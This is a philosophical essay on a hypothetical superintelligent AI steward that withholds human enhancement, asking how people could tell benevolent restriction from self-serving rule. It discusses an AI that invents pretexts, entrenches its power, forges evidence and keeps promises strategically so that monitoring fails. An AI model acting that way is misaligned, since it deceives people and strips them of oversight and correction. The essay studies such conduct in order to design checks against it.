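In *What is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant compared people under guardianship to cattle that dare not take a step without the harness of their cart. The guardians first make people this timid, then show them the danger of walking alone. Kant thought the danger was "not so great", because people would learn to walk after a few falls. But one fall usually frightens them out of trying again.

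Kant accepts that the guardians are right about their wards. A man raised under guardianship really can't use his own reason for the present, since "no one has ever let him try it out". A steward might likewise be right that the woman couldn't cope with a thousandfold increase, but have caused this itself by never letting anyone grow by a smaller amount. Proof that people are unready is therefore poor evidence that a restriction is justified. It would help more to know what the steward had done to make them ready.

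Kant also thought that people grow fond of being looked after, and that most regard independence as dangerous. If 90% of people told a pollster they were happy to wait for enhancement, that would be a weak defence for the steward, because they would never have met an enhanced person and everything they knew about the risks might have come from the steward.

The woman differs from Kant's wards in two ways. Kant blamed their dependence on a lack of courage, not a lack of reason, but she showed courage by asking, and the gap in ability between her and the steward is real. Her mistakes might also be much worse. People can correct bad reasoning about religion, Kant's main example, but they can't recover from a plague that kills everyone. His advice to let people fall a few times therefore suits small enhancements much better than a thousandfold one.

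Kant also asked whether a church council could bind its members by oath to an unchangeable creed and so secure permanent guardianship over the people. He said such a contract would be void even if parliaments and peace treaties confirmed it, because one age can't forbid the next to correct its errors. His test for any law was whether the people could have imposed it on themselves. He thought they could accept a fixed creed for a "short and definitely limited time" if everybody remained free to criticise it in writing.

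In the meantime, Kant expected people to obey. An officer must follow orders and a citizen must pay taxes, but both may publish their objections. On that model, the woman would have to put up with the steward's refusal while it lasted, and the steward would have to let her argue against it in public. Kant added that only an enlightened ruler with a large, disciplined army could tell his subjects to argue as much as they liked, so long as they obeyed. A steward with an enormous lead would be even stronger than that ruler, so it could hardly claim that it had to silence its critics to keep the peace.

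### Rulers who decide who is ready

In *On Liberty*, Mill made an exception to his own principle. He wrote that despotism is a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aims to improve them and actually does so. Until people were able to improve through free and equal discussion, he thought the best they could hope for was to obey a ruler like Akbar or Charlemagne, "if they are so fortunate as to find one". He applied the same idea to international law in a passage published as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, where he wrote that peoples at this stage have no rights as nations, except to treatment that might fit them for nationhood "at the earliest possible period".

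Mill's exception is easy to abuse because the ruler decides who is unready, whether the aim is improvement and whether it is working. If the people object, the ruler can treat their objections as further proof of immaturity. Mill was not a neutral judge either, since he worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. The League of Nations later justified its mandates in similar language.

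Still, a steward would find it hard to use Mill's exception against the woman. Mill counts people as mature once they can be guided by conviction or persuasion, and someone who asks, listens and argues already can be. That threshold does not rise when the ruler becomes cleverer. If a steward instead refused to treat people as mature until they could follow its forecasts, it could keep them from ever qualifying by becoming more intelligent itself.

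A steward that lost the argument about readiness could still appeal to the harm principle, because the need to protect other people doesn't end when people mature. But Mill's demand for actual results is still useful. If the steward said it was preparing people for enhancement, they could ask how much more able they had become since it started.

### Masters who mean well

Even an honest steward might wrong the woman if nobody could check it, because it would still dominate her. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) stresses that the power of "even a benevolent other" takes away freedom. He imagines someone who finds every door open but has to pass a doorkeeper who could close any of them at will, so she can go where she wants only because he lets her.

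The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less interference. He is better off, but it seems odd to say that he is becoming freer. On this view, the remedy is to reduce the master's power over him rather than to make the master a better person. This challenges the whole idea of an aligned steward, since alignment is a way of making the master better.

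Pettit's account also explains why a pretext is a wrong in its own right. He holds that misrepresenting someone's options hinders her choice, as blocking them does. If the steward told the woman that it feared a plague when it actually feared losing its position, she would work on the wrong problem. She might offer to live far from any pathogen instead of promising to leave the steward in charge.

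But not all power over people is domination. In another of Pettit's examples, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he holds the key on her terms. People could give a steward control of enhancement in the same way, with a notice period of years instead of hours. The arrangement would work only if the steward gave up control when the notice period ended.

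Some philosophers in this tradition think power stops being arbitrary when publicly known rules reliably constrain it, and others think the people affected must control it themselves. A steward that always followed its published rules might satisfy the first group. But the rules would have to constrain the steward even if circumstances changed or it wished to break them, and it is hard to see what could ensure that except its own character.

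Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", meaning that it has to justify itself in terms they accept and that they can stop it, ultimately by overthrowing it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, he argues, so however friendly it was, people would be its pets. He thinks this is a strong reason to halt research that might produce one. He also expects people to pander to a superintelligence, as pets do to their owners, in case it turned against them. If he is right, public praise for a steward would be worth very little as evidence.

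### When a check could be fatal

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also apply to an all-powerful and perfectly good God, who would dominate people even though many of them want such a God to exist. Luck then imagines a friendly AI that helps humanity transform itself. The transformed people become decadent and decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. The AI would stop them if it could act against their interests, and would otherwise let them do it. Luck thinks it is plainly better for the AI to stop them, and concludes that we should want as much freedom as possible, provided the right kind of agent could still stop us.

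Luck's story resembles the case a steward would make for refusing the woman, because enhancement has corrupted the people in it. But Luck tells readers that the AI steps in for the right reasons, while the woman has to work out for herself whether the steward's reasons are right. He admits he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

The risk of extinction strengthens his reply, because any check that could stop a bad steward might also disable a good one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unchecked steward would rule for its own benefit forever. Suppose also that an override would remove this danger but add a 2% chance of extinction, because somebody might use it to turn off the plague detectors. The override would then be worth having only if permanent rule by a selfish steward were more than a fifth as bad as extinction, since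 a fifth of 10% is 2%. People who think a comfortable life under such a steward would be tolerable will therefore accept much more unchecked power than people who think it would be a kind of death.

Even so, the reply covers only the powers that prevent extinction. It might justify leaving the steward in sole control of the plague detectors, but it doesn't explain why the steward alone should decide whether someone may gain 30 IQ points. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who thinks children need parents with some unchecked power over them, but that parents should choose the least dominating way of raising them. A steward that defended its power by citing the danger of extinction could accept the same duty and give up every power it didn't need to prevent extinction.

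### How much a refusal reveals

Whether people can tolerate a steward's unchecked power depends a good deal on its goals, and its behaviour is some evidence of what they are. The numbers here are invented to show how such evidence adds up, because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose there are 2,000 stewards, half benevolent and half self-serving. A benevolent steward restricts enhancement with probability 0.6, because the dangers are sometimes real. A self-serving one restricts it with probability 0.95, because enhanced people would nearly always threaten its position. So 600 benevolent stewards and 950 self-serving ones restrict enhancement. If the woman knows only that her steward restricts it, the chance that her steward is self-serving rises from 50% to 950 in 1,550, or about 61%. The refusal that upset her is weak evidence that her steward is self-serving, because both kinds would often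 refuse.

Her starting estimate affects her conclusion more than the refusal does. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the steward was self-serving would move to 15%, and someone who began at 90% would move to 93%, so they would still disagree almost as much as before.

Now suppose each steward promises to lift its restriction on a certain date. A new danger occasionally prevents this, so a benevolent steward keeps its promise with probability 0.9, while a self-serving one does so with probability 0.3. Then 540 benevolent stewards and 285 self-serving ones keep their promises. If the woman's steward is one of them, the chance that it is self-serving falls to about 35%.

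| What the steward does | Benevolent | Self-serving | Chance it is self-serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts enhancement | 0.6 | 0.95 | 61% |
| Then lifts the restriction on the promised date | 0.9 | 0.3 | 35% |
| Or breaks the promise | 0.1 | 0.7 | 92% |
| Keeps the promise, then enhances critics whom others chose | 0.8 | 0.1 | 6% |

A kept promise is reassuring only because the example assumes that self-serving stewards seldom keep their promises. A patient self-serving steward might keep nearly all of them. It would lose almost nothing by ending a limit on memory enhancement, and the trust it earned might help it refuse larger increases for centuries. If self-serving stewards kept the promise as often as benevolent ones, the chance would stay at 61%.

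A long run of kept promises doesn't solve this. Suppose that 30% of self-serving stewards are patient and keep every promise that doesn't threaten their position, while the rest break the first. Five kept promises then leave the chance that a steward is self-serving at about 45%. That is higher than after the first promise, because benevolent stewards sometimes miss a date and the patient self-serving ones never do. If each promise were instead a separate test with the same odds, five kept promises would cut the chance to under 1%.

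People would therefore learn most from actions that a self-serving steward couldn't take without losing what it wants, such as making its critics much more capable, particularly if it couldn't undo the enhancement afterwards. But a benevolent steward also has security reasons to avoid such actions. A gain of 30 IQ points would be safe, but it would provide little evidence because a self-serving steward would have little to fear from it. Larger gains would provide better evidence but carry more risk, so a steward that wanted people to trust it would have to accept some danger.

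### Signs of a pretext

A steward that keeps changing its reasons deserves suspicion. Suppose it first refuses the woman because she might release a pathogen. Once its vaccines can stop any pathogen, it refuses because her values might change, and once it can detect such changes, it says enhanced people would frighten the public. All three reasons might be true, but they call for different restrictions. Fear of pathogens calls for keeping enhanced people out of laboratories, while fear of changing values calls for small steps with an examination after each. If the refusal stays the same while the reasons change, the stated reasons probably aren't the real ones. An honest steward might look similar if it faced several dangers at once, but it could have listed them all at the beginning. A careful deceiver would avoid changing its reasons by choosing one that always applies, such as "stability".

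An order with no end date is suspicious for the reason Kant gave, unless the steward offers a testable condition for lifting it. But an end date alone doesn't justify trust, because the steward could let one order lapse and issue another the next morning under a different name. People should ask what they can do after the date that they couldn't do before.

Some dangers are too risky to describe. If the steward found one of Nielsen's recipes for ruin, explaining its worry might give the recipe away. But secrecy meant to protect people should cover only what would help an attacker. Knowing how many attacks the steward stopped last year, or how often its past forecasts were right, would rarely help anyone build a weapon. If the steward hid those figures too, it might be hiding how weak its case was. A deceptive steward could still publish plenty of harmless statistics, some of them false, so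 people would need a way to check a few of them independently.

Exemptions for favoured people suggest a pretext if the stated reason applies equally to them. But the steward might have chosen them because it has known them for decades and trusts them, or because it needs defenders. The test is whether someone with the same qualities whom it doesn't favour would get the same answer. A self-serving steward could pass this test by enhancing nobody, since it may have no human friends to favour. The revealing exemption might then be its own freedom to keep growing, much like the nuclear states' right to keep their weapons.

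Refusing outside review is perhaps the clearest sign of a pretext. In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that beings with human faculties can be rationally sure of an opinion only if others are completely free to contradict it. He noted that even the Roman Catholic Church, which he considered the most intolerant of churches, heard a "devil's advocate" before declaring anybody a saint. A steward doesn't have human faculties and might be right without critics, but the people who have to trust it would still need them. It could honestly turn away a particular reviewer who might leak a weapon design, but not every reviewer. Accepting review doesn't rule out a pretext either, because a clever deceiver would welcome reviewers it had chosen and show them only the evidence that supported it.

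Finally, a steward might restrict knowledge that threatens only its own position, much as North Carolina let enslaved people learn arithmetic but not reading. Such knowledge is hard to identify, because someone who understood how to disable the steward could also disable the protections it maintains. Goertzel's Nanny could use its mandate to protect itself to suppress nearly any knowledge of its weaknesses. Knowledge that could embarrass the steward but not disable it is easier to judge. A list of the steward's past mistakes or an essay arguing for its replacement would not help anyone make a plague, and it is hard to think of a security reason for suppressing either.

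These signs are not independent, since a steward able to fake one could probably fake most of the others. They also help only people who know they are living under a restriction. The philosophers Price and Vold worry that ethically superior AIs might limit people's options so skilfully that "we don't notice the fences", and ask whether anyone wants to live in a "well-curated moral zoo". A steward could arrange education and entertainment so that people seldom thought to ask for a thousandfold increase. A century without any requests might be a worse sign than a long list of refusals.

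### Evidence that has to stay secret

If the steward can't publish its reasons for refusing the woman, it could make them harder to change later by writing them down in full, encrypting the document and giving copies to thousands of people. It could divide the key among several groups that distrust one another, so that they could open the document only if they agreed to. Once the danger had passed, they would read it and compare it with what the steward had said in public. This would expose a reason invented afterwards, but not a false reason the steward had given from the start. If the danger never passed, nobody would read the document.

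It might be better to let a few people see the evidence now. The steward could enhance perhaps 20 trusted reviewers until they could follow its forecasts. They would see everything, including the weapon designs, and tell everyone else whether the reason was sound without explaining why. This would add only about 20 dangerous people. To limit the risk, they might agree to live away from laboratories and accept act limits that nobody else had to accept.

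The steward would have to do the enhancing, so it could also change what the reviewers thought of it. An experiment could help detect this. Suppose all 20 reviewers are critics of the steward. After enhancing them, it shows its secret evidence to ten of them, chosen by lot, and waits before showing it to the others. If nine of the ten who saw the evidence now support the restriction, and only one of the others does, the evidence probably persuaded the first group. If nine in each group support it, something about the enhancement changed their minds. That result would be hard to interpret, because their greater ability might have helped them see that the steward was right.

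The steward could also forge the evidence. Reviewers less capable than the steward might not notice, but they could choose which claims to investigate and use their own instruments. Suppose the steward's case rests on 100 claims, five of which are false. If the reviewers check 20 at random, they have about a 68% chance of finding at least one false claim. If they check 40, the chance is about 93%. But if the steward needed only one false claim, checking 20 would catch it only a fifth of the time. The reviewers would do better to start with the claims that the conclusion depends on most.

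### Who would choose the reviewers

If the steward chose its own reviewers, their approval would mean little. Elections might not work much better. Pettit thinks elected watchdogs would try to please the supporters who put them in office. He would rather have them appointed to a clearly defined task, under rules that make them transparent and accountable, as many countries appoint judges and heads of statistical offices. He also proposes a "tough-luck test", under which people who lose from a decision should have good reason to think they were unlucky and that nobody hostile to them rigged it.

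An elected assembly could satisfy this test by drawing up a list of a few hundred qualified people, including well-known critics of the steward, and choosing the reviewers from it by lot. The steward could strike out three names, in case it knew that somebody was dangerous, but no more, because with unlimited strikes it could remove everyone except its admirers. The assembly's members would be below parity, but they wouldn't need to understand the forecasts to recognise who had been honest and independent in the past.

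If reviewers could only publish an opinion, the steward would still be unchecked. Sparrow's condition requires that someone can stop a ruler who fails to convince people, and the steward could ignore a critical report. It could instead agree in advance that a vote by 15 of the 20 reviewers would automatically end the limits on modest enhancement. A wrong decision about modest enhancement would probably be reversible, so the steward couldn't use the danger of extinction as an excuse to refuse. If it agreed and then ignored the vote, people would learn a lot about it, even if they couldn't make it obey.

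Reviewers could also become guardians, since they, like defenders who were enhanced first, would have a reason to prolong the restriction. Fixed terms would help, provided that each year's new recruits were enhanced too and no reviewer could choose her successor. Kant hoped that some guardians would free themselves and teach others to think for themselves, but he warned that a public raised on prejudice might force its guardians to submit to it again. Similarly, reviewers who announced that people were ready for enhancement might face a frightened public demanding that they reconsider.

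The woman would also have to trust people far more able than she was. Intermediate groups could make that easier. A thousandfold increase is three tenfold steps, so people at ten times her ability could question those at a hundred times, who could question the reviewers at a thousand. She would then have to judge only the group closest to her, whose members might include her former neighbours. If each of the three judgements were 95% reliable and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 86% of the time. But if the steward had made the same alteration to everyone it enhanced, the errors would not be independent, and she would still be relying on the steward.
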